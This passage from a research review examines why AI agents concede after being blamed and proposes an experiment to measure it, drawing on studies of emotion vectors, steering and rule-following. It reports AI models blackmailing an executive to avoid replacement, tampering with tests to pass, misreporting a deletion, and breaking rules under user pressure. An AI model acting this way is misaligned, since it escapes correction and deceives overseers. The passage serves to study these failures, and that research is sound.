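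## Why a model gives way: training, its own earlier words and its internal representations

Suppose a careful experiment showed that the shop's agent gives out the address more often after a customer blames it. Training may have taught the model to accommodate people who complain, in which case the accusation alone would cause the disclosure and the apology would be a by-product. The apology could instead contribute to the disclosure, because it stays in the conversation and the model's later replies tend to be consistent with it. Or the accusation could activate an internal representation of guilt, which then changes what the model does.

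These explanations overlap, because training also produces a model's tendency to be consistent and its internal representations. But they differ on the immediate cause of a concession, which could be the user's accusation, the model's apology, or the model's internal activity when it answers the request.

### Training on human writing and on people's preferences

To predict the next word of a story, a model has to consider what the characters feel. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the company's research on its model Claude, gives the example of a character consumed by guilt, who makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. A model trained on many such stories could learn that people who admit a wrong usually try to make up for it.

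Post-training cannot cover every situation, and Anthropic suggests the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about human behaviour. If post-training hasn't covered how to handle an unreasonable demand for amends, the assistant may do what a guilty person in a story would do.

Preference training could strengthen the habit, since people comparing two replies to a complaint may well prefer the one that apologises and offers something. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) describe a conflict between following society's rules and serving the user, two aims that developers train into the same model. They suggest that a signal from the user can activate the aim of serving the user strongly enough to override the aim of following the rules.

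The researchers tested twelve models as a company's purchasing assistant. The assistant had to recommend one of five suppliers of printer toner, and the company's legal department had told it about a state environmental regulation. The two suppliers with the relevant certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others and took about a week to deliver. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation, the fine for breaking it and what the user said.

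When the prompt described the regulation without a direct command and mentioned a small, unlikely fine, every model given an urgent order recommended a certified supplier in 9% of trials or fewer. GPT-OSS-120B did so in 9% of trials with the urgent order, but in 67% when the user openly declared that they were overriding the regulation. This fits the training explanation, because an urgent order looks like a request for help, while an open override looks like a challenge to the rules. Like an urgent order, a repair request makes breaking a rule look like help.

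The urgency result is less striking than it sounds because the user's message named both certified suppliers and said that their delivery times were too long, which nearly determined the answer. Some models also recommended certified suppliers too rarely for pressure to lower the rate much. Without any pressure from the user, Gemma 4 never recommended one under these conditions, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so in only 8% of trials.

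The study also cannot show that preference training caused the failures. Across the main versions of the rule and the fine, the models followed the regulation in 43.5% to 89.5% of trials, and developers' descriptions of their training did not predict where a model would fall in that range. Wang and colleagues provide better causal evidence, though not about guilt specifically. They trained models on flattering answers, and the models then refused less often.

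If training has taught models to respond directly to blame, an accusation should raise compliance even when the model never apologises. Comparing the same model before and after preference training would show which stage of training was responsible. If the effect is already present before preference training, training on human writing is enough to produce it.

### An admission stays in the conversation

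A chat model produces each word of a reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. Once the shop's agent has written that it spoiled a birthday, every later reply has to follow from that sentence. A flat refusal to help may then be less likely than it would have been at the start.

Jordan prefers an explanation of this kind for the effect of concessions, namely that a model keeps to the terms of its earlier refusal. If this also applies to apologies, their exact wording would matter. An agent that writes "I gave you the wrong date" has committed itself to very little, but one that writes "I will do whatever it takes to put this right" contradicts itself if it refuses the next demand.

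Okamoto and colleagues tested whether a model's earlier conduct affects its later conduct, though they did not study apologies. They continued conversations in which the assistant had recommended a certified supplier. The user then said that a manager wanted the cheapest option and asked for a new recommendation. The table shows how often five of the models still recommended a certified supplier, depending on what they had already resisted. In all these trials, the fine was small and the assistant had instructions to follow the law whatever users requested.

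| Model | No earlier pressure | After resisting a manager's order | After resisting an order that also cited the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% | 95% | 82% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 31% | 67% | 85% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 46% | 80% | 90% |
| Mistral Small | 13% | 28% | 36% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 50% | 0% | 60% |

Four of the models were firmer after resisting pressure. GLM was firmer after one kind of order but gave way every time after the other. The researchers interpret the general pattern as commitment, meaning that a model holds a position longer once it has had to defend it.

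Two other explanations are possible. The model may have happened to argue most firmly for the regulation in the conversations where it resisted the first order, and those arguments could have protected it later even without the pressure. The follow-up also nearly repeated the order that the model had just resisted, so the model already had an answer to it. The groups were small too, with at most 25 trials per condition before the researchers excluded conversations in which the assistant had not followed the regulation.

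Commitment can also make a violation harder to correct. When Kimi K2.5, the model that Ash ran on, had broken the rule without any pressure, it switched to a certified supplier 62% of the time after a neutral request to double-check. When it had broken the rule after the user mentioned a tight budget, it switched 20% of the time. DeepSeek's rate fell less, from 16% to 0%, and the rates for Mistral and GLM barely changed.

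Consistency can't be the only influence, because a model that simply stuck to its earlier words would have kept its bad answers as well as its good ones. After the neutral request to double-check, most models kept 80% to 100% of their recommendations of certified suppliers but often corrected their recommendations of uncertified ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments by Ufeoshi and colleagues, some models were also inconsistent, apologising for defecting and then defecting again.

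If the consistency explanation is right, removing the apology from the conversation should lower compliance even if the accusation stays. An apology inserted by a researcher should also work as well as one the model wrote, because the model continues from the same text in both cases.

### How researchers find a representation of guilt

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for internal representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. At each layer, the model's activity for a token is a long list of numbers. An emotion vector is a list of the same length that describes the direction in which the activity shifts when a particular emotion is relevant. The researchers extracted these vectors in five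 steps:

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, including "happy", "desperate" and "guilty".
2. They had Claude write 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, which makes 1,200 stories about a character who feels guilty.
3. They fed the stories back into the model and recorded its activity at each layer. For each story, they averaged the activity from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.
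4. They averaged these results over all the stories about one emotion, then subtracted the average over all the emotions. The result for "guilty" describes how guilty stories differ from emotional stories in general.
5. They recorded the model's activity on emotionally neutral text and identified the main patterns of variation, enough to account for half of the variance. They removed these patterns from each vector, so that it would depend less on features of text that have nothing to do with emotion.

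The researchers measured how active an emotion was at a given point in a conversation by calculating how far the model's activity there pointed in the direction of that emotion's vector. They mostly used activity from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

In basic checks, the "guilty" vector made the model more likely to produce the words "guilt", "conscience", "shame" and "blamed". The vectors also detected emotions in messages that did not name them, such as one from a user who forgot their mother's birthday and was caught at a party instead.

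In that example, however, the user is the guilty one. An accusation could work through this representation only if the vector became active when the model was about to answer for its own mistake. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the model's activity at the end of the user's message with its activity just before the reply, using eight messages in which the two should differ. The two measurements were almost uncorrelated (0.11). Activity just before the reply predicted the emotions in the reply much better (0.87) than activity at the end of the user's message did (0.59). The model therefore does more than copy the user's emotion.

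In one of the eight messages, the user complained that the model's last response had been useless and had wasted their time. Claude answered that the user was right to call that out, although the published prompt contains no earlier response. The researchers give calm as an example of what the model prepares to express when a user criticises it. One message is weak evidence, but it suggests that a model may write contrite words without a strong internal representation of guilt.

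### A representation is not a lasting mood

The vectors mostly represent the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text. When Claude writes a story, they follow the character's emotions and may return to the assistant's when the story ends. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity throughout a conversation, but the model can draw on representations it formed earlier in the text.

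An apology could therefore affect a request several messages later only through the conversation and the internal activity it produces. This makes it harder to tell whether the model gives way because of internal guilt or because it is staying consistent with its earlier words, since removing the apology would remove both the admission and the activity connected with it.

*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of the research on Claude, argues that an emotion in a person or animal reorganises attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, and that the vectors influence what Claude writes without doing this. This is an objection to calling the vectors emotions, even "functional" ones, and leaves open whether they can lead a model to break a rule.

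### What steering with "desperate" and "calm" did

A vector that becomes active before an action might accompany it without contributing to it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding the vector to the model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model runs.

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested how steering affects Claude's preferences. They asked Claude to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64 and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. If the model would otherwise choose two activities equally often, a 212-point gain for one means the model chooses it about 77% of the time.

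They then tested behaviour that matters more for safety. In one set of scenarios, Claude plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail in 22% of trials. Steering it towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering it towards "calm" lowered it. Anthropic says that the released model rarely behaves this way.

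The same two vectors affected reward hacking, which means passing a test by a trick instead of doing the task. The model had to write programs that met impossible requirements, but it could exploit a weakness in the tests. Adding "desperate" increased cheating, and adding "calm" reduced it. When the researchers reduced "calm", the cheating came with outbursts in capital letters. When they added "desperate", the model sometimes cheated just as much while its written reasoning stayed composed. The wording of a reply is therefore an unreliable guide to the model's internal representations, and an effusive apology may be poor evidence of internal guilt.

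Other negative emotions had mixed effects on the model's behavior. Moderate anger increased blackmail, but at high levels of anger the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" representation also increased blackmail, which suggests that this representation normally makes blackmail less likely.

Guilt could also restrain a model. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos Preview, says that positive emotion vectors increased destructive actions in that model and negative ones reduced them. These secondhand notes are weak evidence, but they agree with the result for "nervous". However, representing an action as wrong does not always prevent it. Anthropic reports finding internal signs that the later Claude Mythos 5 recognised some destructive actions as transgressions while carrying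 them out.

None of the steering results in Anthropic's summary involves the "guilty" vector. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion representations influence sycophancy, but that finding does not test how Claude responds to boundary-crossing requests. The research establishes that Claude has a representation of guilt and that some emotion vectors can change its behavior. Showing that guilt makes Claude more compliant would require another experiment.

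### Guilt and shame before a model cheats

Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about guilt in *Breaking Bad*, a study of what happens inside models before they cheat on programming tasks. They had three open models write stories about everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano or recovering data, that were going well or badly. They subtracted the models' average internal activity for the stories that were going well from the average for those going badly, which gave a direction they call "task badness". The stories contained no cheating, and the researchers told the models to leave out emotional language.

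They then gave the model Qwen3.6-27B a programming task with contradictory tests, which it could pass only by tampering with them. Task badness and the "guilty", "ashamed" and "remorseful" vectors all rose over the ten turns before the model first tampered with the tests. In a randomly chosen pair of runs, one with cheating and one without, these vectors would rise more in the run with cheating about 70% to 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

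Guilt-related activity therefore rose before the model cheated, and may have been a reaction to repeated failure or to the model's reasoning about an act it was considering. Activity related to many other negative emotions rose at the same time, so the result doesn't show that guilt in particular caused the cheating.

Steering gives some evidence that the whole group of emotions matters. The table shows how often Qwen cheated on one task when the researchers subtracted different directions at the same strength.

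| Direction subtracted | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Random direction | about 97% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Emotional part of task badness | 33% |
| Remaining part of task badness | 70% |

The emotional part is a blend closest to "desperate", "overwhelmed", "ashamed" and "frustrated". It reduced cheating more than desperation alone did, so shame may contribute. But the researchers did not report steering with "guilty" or "ashamed" separately, and even nostalgia had some effect.

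The steering was also about ten times stronger than the natural rise before a cheat, so the natural rise probably explains only part of the cheating. Results were less consistent in the other models. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random directions reduced it further, to 1 run in 146. In Gemma-4-31B, subtracting task badness reduced cheating on one task and had no clear effect on another where the instructions did not plainly forbid the shortcut.

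After Qwen tampered with the tests, task badness fell almost to the level seen on solvable tasks. This looks like the relief that some psychologists think guilty people get from making amends. A simpler explanation is that the vector measures how badly the task is going, and the task was no longer going badly once the tests passed.

### Shame in the prompt

Steering acts directly on a model's internal activity, but a user can only send words. *Under Pressure* (Usman, 2026) tested how wording affects Qwen 3.5 0.8B, a very small model with 0.8 billion parameters. The model attempted four impossible programming tasks, then received feedback in one of eight styles, with 20 conversations per style.

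The shame message told the model that it had already failed and that others had solved similar problems with no trouble. None of the 20 final answers contained words that Usman counted as signs of a shortcut. In the "pressure" condition, the user said that only the visible tests mattered that day and that a narrow shortcut was acceptable. Such words appeared in 11 of 20 answers. Explicit permission seems to have had far more influence than shame.

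The scoring exaggerates the contrast. The list of telltale phrases included "visible tests" and "narrow shortcut", which both appear in the pressure message, so a model that only repeated the user's words would count as taking a shortcut. A stricter measure counted answers that passed all the visible tests but failed some hidden ones. By that measure, pressure produced 3 cases in 20 and shame produced none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

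A result of zero in only 20 conversations is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%. Shame may still have done some harm, since only 2 of the 20 answers acknowledged that the task was impossible, compared with 7 after a calm message, though this difference could also be due to chance. The shame message criticised the model's competence but didn't say the model had harmed anyone or offer it a way to make amends, so it tested only part of guilt framing.

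Usman also measured how far each message shifted the model's internal activity from its activity after the calm message. Urgency produced the largest shift but signs of a shortcut in only 3 of 20 answers, while pressure produced the smallest shift and the most signs of a shortcut. A large internal shift after an emotional message therefore does not necessarily mean that the message will change what the model does. In a small steering test, the "pressure" direction made the model less likely to choose a shortcut, contrary to expectation, but the test used only four prompts.

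### Steering did what abuse alone did not

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, compared steering with hostile conversations more directly. They extracted a direction for pain from 25 open models by contrasting sentences about painful situations with ones about fear, anger, other bad events and neutral topics. They defined pain broadly, to include humiliation and being forced to act against one's values. The direction makes words such as "hurt", "shame", "guilt" and "worthless" more likely.

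They then measured the direction's activity in 420 short conversations as z-scores, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. The activity averaged +0.43 when the user mistreated the model and −0.60 when the user was suffering. Accusations of moral failure scored +0.48, insults +0.64 and repeated rejection of the model's work +0.72. In the parcel story, an accusation might therefore activate this direction, while the customer's sadness about the birthday would not.

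To test whether the direction affects behaviour, the researchers gave Qwen 2.5 32B a choice between two buttons with different descriptions. They had first trained the model to stop denying that it has inner states, because the denials kept it from engaging with the task. The table shows how often the model chose the harmful option with and without steering.

| Harmful option and its alternative | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
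|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out a harmful request, or decline | 9% | 41% | 34% | 58% | 60% |
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |

The first row is the most relevant to guilt manipulation and the least specific to pain. Random directions raised the rate from 9% to 41%, so much of the increase may come from disturbing the model's activity in any direction. The pain direction raised the rate by 19 percentage points more than random directions did, and the sadness direction raised it almost as much. These figures come from choices between buttons, which did not require the model to produce any harmful content.

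The effect seems to arise because the model becomes worse at taking harm into account, not because it is trying to placate the user, escape an unpleasant state or make amends as a person might. Under pain steering, the model agreed with a user's false claim in only 3% of trials, compared with 11% under random directions. When one button was described as relieving its pain with no downside, it chose that button 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. When the researchers asked which of two buttons was better to press and which was worse, the steered model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts.

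Without steering, the model never chose the photo-deletion button in 560 opportunities across 140 conversations in which the user gaslit, insulted or dismissed it. The pain direction was active in conversations of this kind, so its natural activity was not enough to produce the behaviour that steering produced. This is good evidence that a hostile message can activate a negative representation without making a model harmful.

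This result is weaker evidence about guilt manipulation. Deleting a family's photos is extreme and makes amends to no one, and the unsteered model never chose it in ordinary conversations either. The option to carry out a harmful request would have been a more sensitive test, because the unsteered model chose it 9% of the time. Tagliabue and colleagues say that milder options and longer conversations still need testing.

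Follow-up work gives another reason not to equate guilty language with a guilty state. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), steering with the pain direction made a model complete neutral prompts with words such as "guilty", "ashamed" and "worthless". At the strongest setting, all 10 completions contained such words, compared with none without steering. But in 6 of those 10, the words appeared in lists the model wrote itself, such as multiple-choice answers, so steering had changed its vocabulary without making it admit fault.

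### An observation that would separate the explanations

To find out which explanation is right, a researcher could keep the customer's accusation and the request for the address the same, then separately remove the agent's apology from the conversation and subtract the "guilty" vector while the agent processes the request and writes its answer. If blame raises compliance at all, the explanations predict different results.

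| Main cause of the rise | Apology removed, no steering | Apology kept, "guilty" subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| A trained response to the accusation | Compliance stays high | Compliance stays high |
| Consistency with the apology | Compliance falls | Compliance stays high |
| Internal representation of guilt | Compliance falls only if the vector becomes less active | Compliance falls |

The last column is the most informative, because the wording of the conversation stays the same. A fall there would count as evidence for internal guilt only if subtracting a random direction or an unrelated emotion had a clearly smaller effect, and if the agent still recognised its mistake. When Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues subtracted too much task badness, Qwen stopped cheating but began to report that failing tests had passed. Similarly, if the agent refused to give out the address because it no longer registered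 that the parcel was late, its refusal would not be evidence about guilt.

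## How to measure whether an apology makes a model more compliant

A researcher needs access to a model's internal activity to subtract a "guilty" vector, and companies rarely give outsiders that access. Editing a conversation is easier, because many commercial services let the person sending a request write the earlier messages, including the model's own. An outside researcher could therefore test whether the apology matters without looking inside the model. The compliance rates in the experiment proposed below are invented, except those attributed to a named study.

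### Four versions of one conversation

Every version of the conversation follows the parcel story and ends with the customer asking for another customer's address. The versions differ in whether the customer accuses the agent of spoiling the birthday or complains just as unhappily without blaming anyone, and in whether the agent's reply includes an apology.

Statisticians call this a factorial design. The invented results below show how often the agent discloses the address.

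| | Apology removed | Apology present |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral complaint | a = 5% | b = 7% |
| Accusation | c = 6% | d = 12% |

The main effect of each factor is its average effect across both versions of the other factor. The interaction is how much an accusation changes the effect of the apology.

- Main effect of the accusation: ½[(c − a) + (d − b)] = ½[1 + 5] = 3 percentage points
- Main effect of the apology: ½[(b − a) + (d − c)] = ½[2 + 6] = 4 percentage points
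- Interaction: (d − c) − (b − a) = 6 − 2 = 4 percentage points

In this example, apologising raises the agent's disclosure rate by 6 percentage points after an accusation but only 2 after a neutral complaint. Teaching the agent to acknowledge the delay without apologising would cut the rate from 12% to 6% for customers who accuse it.

*Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues, 2026) traces these definitions to the statistician Frank Yates in the 1930s. Yates halved the interaction, which would make it 2 points here. The halved figure is as precise as the main effects, and adding it to or subtracting it from the apology's main effect gives the effect in each row (4 + 2 = 6 and 4 − 2 = 2). Researchers should state whether they halved the interaction they report.

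The design is efficient because every conversation helps to estimate both main effects. In ISIS-2, a trial that Walwyn and colleagues describe, 17,187 patients with suspected heart attacks received a clot-dissolving drug, aspirin, both or neither, so each patient helped to test both drugs. The researchers assumed that neither drug changed the effect of the other. That assumption would be unsafe here because an apology may matter mainly when there is an accusation to make up for. The experiment therefore has to be large enough to estimate the interaction between the two.

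Researchers also need to choose in advance whether to measure the interaction in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose the apology doubled disclosures in both rows, from 5% to 10% and from 6% to 12%. The interaction would be 1 percentage point, but there would be no interaction as a ratio. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors* (2020) proves that when two factors each multiply a risk, their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Percentage points suit this experiment better because they give the number of extra addresses disclosed.

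### Adding and removing the apology

The experiment should vary only the apology in the agent's reply. Both versions can state that the parcel was late and that the shop has recorded the delay. One version then adds an apology, and the other adds a neutral sentence of the same length, perhaps about the tracking number. Further experiments could vary an admission of fault or an offer of repair in the same way.

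A model may react to the editing itself. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) edited models' side of a conversation to contradict their stable preferences on trivial matters, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. When asked, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 9% to 35% of the insertions as foreign, depending on the method, and never said that text it had written was foreign. When the researchers replaced a complete earlier reply, the method closest to this proposal, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference in 28% of trials without identifying the reply as foreign.

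If an experiment leaves the apology out of one version of a conversation, a model that normally apologises might do so in its next message instead. The two versions would then differ less than intended, and the experiment would underestimate the apology's effect. Researchers should therefore record whether the apology reappears, but keep those conversations in the main analysis, because dropping them would leave an unrepresentative set of conversations in one version.

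Wang, Mahajan and colleagues found that an unfamiliar style makes an insertion easier to detect, so both versions should use sentences from the model's own replies. Both should also contain the same amount of editing. A third set of conversations could leave the model's natural apology untouched. If the model complies at a different rate there than in the edited version with an apology, the editing itself has an effect. The researcher can also copy each finished conversation and ask the model in the copy whether it wrote the earlier reply, so that the question cannot influence the result.

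### Fault, remedy and victim

The experiments on people suggest three more factors. In each case the agent's instructions and the requested address stay the same.

| Factor | First version | Second version | If the first version has the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongdoing | The conversation shows the agent promising delivery by Friday | The agent never mentioned Friday | The model's own record matters, beyond the customer's claim |
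| Purpose of the request | The customer presents the address as a way to make up for the delay | The customer wants it for an unrelated reason | The model is responding to the chance of repair |
| Requester | The customer whose parcel was late | Another customer in the same support chat | The model favours the person it wronged |

Crossing all five factors gives 32 versions of the conversation, but these don't require 32 separate experiments. Pashley, Libgober and Dasgupta (2025) show this in *Analysis and sample-size determination for $2^K$ audit experiments with binary response*, using a pilot study of discrimination by lawyers. Ninety-six Californian lawyers each received an email from an invented client whose race, gender and income varied, which made eight versions with 12 lawyers each. Twelve lawyers are too few to measure the response to any one version precisely, but the estimated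 effect of race uses all 96. The lawyers answered 18 of the 48 emails whose names suggested a white client and 9 of the 48 whose names suggested a black client, a difference of 18.75 percentage points.

In the same study, a name that suggests a client's race may also suggest the client's wealth, which is one reason to vary income separately. An accusation poses a similar problem because it usually sounds angrier than a complaint without blame, and anger might change the model's behaviour by itself. People who don't know the purpose of the experiment should therefore rate both messages for anger and distress beforehand, and the researcher should rewrite them until the ratings match.

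If 32 versions are too many to write well, researchers can run a carefully chosen half of them. Walwyn and colleagues describe a trial of feedback to hospital staff that used 32 of 64 possible combinations. Researchers who do this can't tell some interactions apart, so it suits an initial screening better than a final test.

### Why the experiment needs two baselines

All these versions contain a conversation about a late parcel, so comparing them cannot show whether the customer would have done better by simply asking for the address. Testing that requires a direct baseline, in which the customer makes only the request. If the baseline is 4%, the 12% in the earlier table consists of 4 points from the request alone, 1 from discussing the late parcel, 1 from the accusation, 2 from the apology, and 4 from combining the accusation with the apology.

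The neutral complaint is the matched control for the accusation. A second matched control, an equally long conversation about a parcel that arrived on time, would show how the complaint itself affects compliance.

The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion, as it did in Jordan's experiment on concessions. Pooled across all nine models, opening with a harmless question lowered compliance by 17.8 percentage points. Compared with that control, a tactic that lowered compliance by 10 points relative to asking directly would appear to raise it by 7.8. Using the harmless question as the baseline would have changed the conclusion about concessions for five of the nine models.

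Jordan concludes that such tactics must be measured against the direct request. That comparison shows whether a tactic gains an attacker anything, but not whether the accusation caused the change, because the direct request also lacks the rest of the conversation. Researchers also need to test a conversation that leaves out only the accusation, since they can't correct for the difference afterwards with a fixed adjustment. On refusals taken from public test sets, a harmless question had no effect or slightly raised compliance.

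### How many conversations it takes

Reciprocity raised compliance from 24% to 31% in the persuasion experiments by Meincke and colleagues, which is a reasonable guide to the size of effect to look for. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, and a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no effect. The number of independent conversations in each arm, or side of the comparison, is then

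n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 × 0.76 + 0.31 × 0.69) ÷ 0.07² ≈ 635

or about 640 with a small margin. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the significance level and the power, the middle bracket measures the random variation in the two arms, and 0.07 is the difference to detect.

In the two-factor design, each arm covers two of the four versions, so 320 conversations per version, or 1,280 in total, are enough for both main effects. Measured as a difference between differences, without Yates's halving, the interaction has four times the variance of a main effect, so detecting an interaction of 7 points takes about 5,100 conversations. An experiment just large enough for the main effects will probably miss an interaction of the same size.

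These figures assume that every conversation uses a new item, meaning a different story and a different record to disclose. Researchers often repeat items because writing a new one takes longer than running another conversation. But if an agent has already disclosed an address in nine conversations, a tenth with the same item adds little information. With ten repeats per item and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the number of conversations needed rises by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5 = 5.5, to about 3,500 per arm.

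| Repeats per item | Items needed per arm | Conversations per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 640 |
| 2 | 480 | 950 |
| 5 | 380 | 1,900 |
| 10 | 350 | 3,500 |
| 100 | 320 | 32,000 |

Even with unlimited repeats, a test would still need nearly 320 items, because repeats average out the randomness in a model's answers to each item but not the randomness in which items were chosen (Miller 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). Jordan's data show the same pattern. On Opus 5, one conversation for each of 60 items measured the effect of a concession to within about 12.9 points either way. Ten conversations for each of 10 items measured it only to within 19.4 points, despite using more conversations per condition.

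Treating repeats as independent makes results look more certain than they are. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. For related questions, it calculates uncertainty by resampling each question together with all its variants. The same method works for items and their repeats.

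Researchers need far fewer items if they use pairing, which means testing the same items in both arms and analysing the difference for each item. Some addresses will be easier to obtain than others whatever the customer says, and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. With ten repeats, the number of items needed falls from 350 to about 190 if the items' compliance rates in the two arms have a correlation of 0.5, and to below 100 if the correlation is 0.8.

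Miller advises against reducing noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, because this changes the behaviour under study and can increase the differences between items.

Finding no significant effect doesn't establish that an apology's effect is negligible. To show that, researchers must decide in advance the largest effect they would consider negligible. If they choose 2 percentage points and the compliance rate is about 7.5%, they need roughly 3,000 independent conversations per arm to have an 80% chance of showing that the effect is within that limit, assuming the apology actually has no effect.

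An experiment on apologies should include two checks that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends. The first compares two batches of identical conversations, which should show no difference. The second tests something already known to have an effect. Getting the model to agree to a smaller request first is a good candidate, because it had the largest effect in the study by Meincke and colleagues. If the experiment can't detect even that effect, a null result for the apology is little evidence that apologies don't work.

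### Invented customers and real rules

The experiment doesn't need dangerous content. Every customer record can have an invented name and address, and the agent can run on an isolated system that captures outgoing messages instead of sending them. The agent still has a clear rule to break, but breaking it harms nobody. However, the results apply only to requests of similar seriousness, since a model that discloses an address after apologising may still refuse to help with a weapon.

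A request is useful only if the model sometimes complies and sometimes refuses, since a request it always refuses cannot show a small effect. Meincke and colleagues ran a pilot to find requests in this middle range. Researchers must then measure compliance with the direct requests again in new conversations, because some will have entered the middle range by luck. Among the requests Jordan selected this way from public test sets, compliance was 42.3% during selection and 23.1% when the models received the same requests again. A tactic with no effect would have appeared to lower compliance by 19 points if compared with the selection figure.

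### Scoring what the agent does

An agent asked for an address may refuse, give all of it, or give part of it, such as the street name. A three-level score for no, partial and full compliance records these differences. Researchers should decide before the experiment whether partial compliance counts as compliance in the main analysis, and also report the results under the other definition.

An agent's own account of what it did is poor evidence. Ash, the agent in the privacy dispute, once reported that it had deleted a secret that was still in the online mailbox. A system log shows which records the agent opened and what it sent. If every dummy address contains a unique invented street name, a program can search the outgoing messages for that name and identify most disclosures without any judgement. The log also shows when an agent sent the address before politely refusing.

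Some replies still need interpretation, for example when the agent describes a house without giving its address. Researchers commonly use language models to judge such replies, but an apology in a reply can bias the judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 models pairs of answers that were identical except for an apology added to the start of one. The models should have rated both answers equally safe, but most preferred the one with the apology. GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time, although one model, Command R, leaned the other way.

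In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had the judges compare answers from two models, with apologies added to one model's answers. The apologies changed that model's win rate by more than 2 points for most judges and by up to 15. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may be less biased, but a researcher would have to check.

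This bias could hide the effect the experiment is meant to measure. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a judge whose error rate differs between types of response can change which attack appears to work best. Suppose the agent discloses the address in 12% of conversations whether or not it has apologised. A judge that detects 95% of disclosures in plain replies and 70% in apologetic ones, and makes no other errors, would report disclosure rates of 11.4% and 8.4%, so the apology would appear to reduce disclosures by 3 percentage points.

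Two language models from companies other than the tested model's developer should therefore act as judges, scoring each reply independently and without knowing which version of the conversation it came from. They should see only the final request and reply, as in Jordan's experiment, because the earlier messages would reveal the version. The researcher can also delete apologies from the final reply before the judges see it, and test on a sample whether the deletions change the scores.

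People should check a sample of replies from every version, because errors may be concentrated in one version and an overall accuracy figure wouldn't show that. The sample should include some replies on which the judges agree. In Jordan's check, a person read 100 replies, chosen mainly from difficult cases. Where the two judges agreed with each other, the person agreed with them on 91.0% of replies. In seven of the eight replies where the person disagreed with both judges, the judges had recorded a refusal and the person saw compliance.

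Replies on which the judges disagree should stay in the data. In Jordan's tests on public benchmarks, the judges disagreed about 18.3% of replies to direct requests and 11.1% of replies after an earlier exchange, so leaving these out would have removed a larger share of the replies to direct requests.

The outcome should be the compliance rate per conversation rather than the share of items on which the agent complied at least once, because that share depends on how many times each item is repeated. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* calculates that an attack that works 1% of the time has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 independent attempts.

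### Counting wrongful refusals

The experiment also needs to measure the share of legitimate requests that the agent refuses, because an agent that refuses every request would never make an improper disclosure but would be useless to customers. Each item should have a second version with the same complaint and the same reply from the agent, but ending in a request that the agent may grant, such as a refund of the postage or a copy of the customer's own address.

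Suppose one agent discloses the address to 12% of customers who accuse it and refuses 3% of legitimate refunds, while another discloses it to 2% and refuses 40%. Counting only disclosures would make the second agent look better despite its many wrongful refusals. Existing tests for excessive refusal won't reveal this problem. Jordan found that current models already answer nearly everything in the older tests, and those tests use single requests without an earlier complaint.

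The versions with a false accusation need a separate score, because an agent could protect the address every time and still tell customers it had made promises it never made. In these versions, the agent should say it has no record of promising delivery by Friday, and the researcher should count how often it instead says it made the promise.

### When a model suspects a test

A model that thinks the shop is a test may behave more carefully than it would with real customers. Researchers should record every remark that suggests the model suspects a test, both in its reply and in any reasoning they can read, and count these separately from remarks that suggest it suspects manipulation. A customer who asks for a stranger's address right after an accusation might prompt either suspicion.

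Conversations in which the model expresses suspicion should stay in the main analysis. If accusations make models more suspicious, excluding these conversations would remove more from the accusation arm than from the others, and the arms would no longer be comparable. The researcher can report the results without these conversations as a secondary check.

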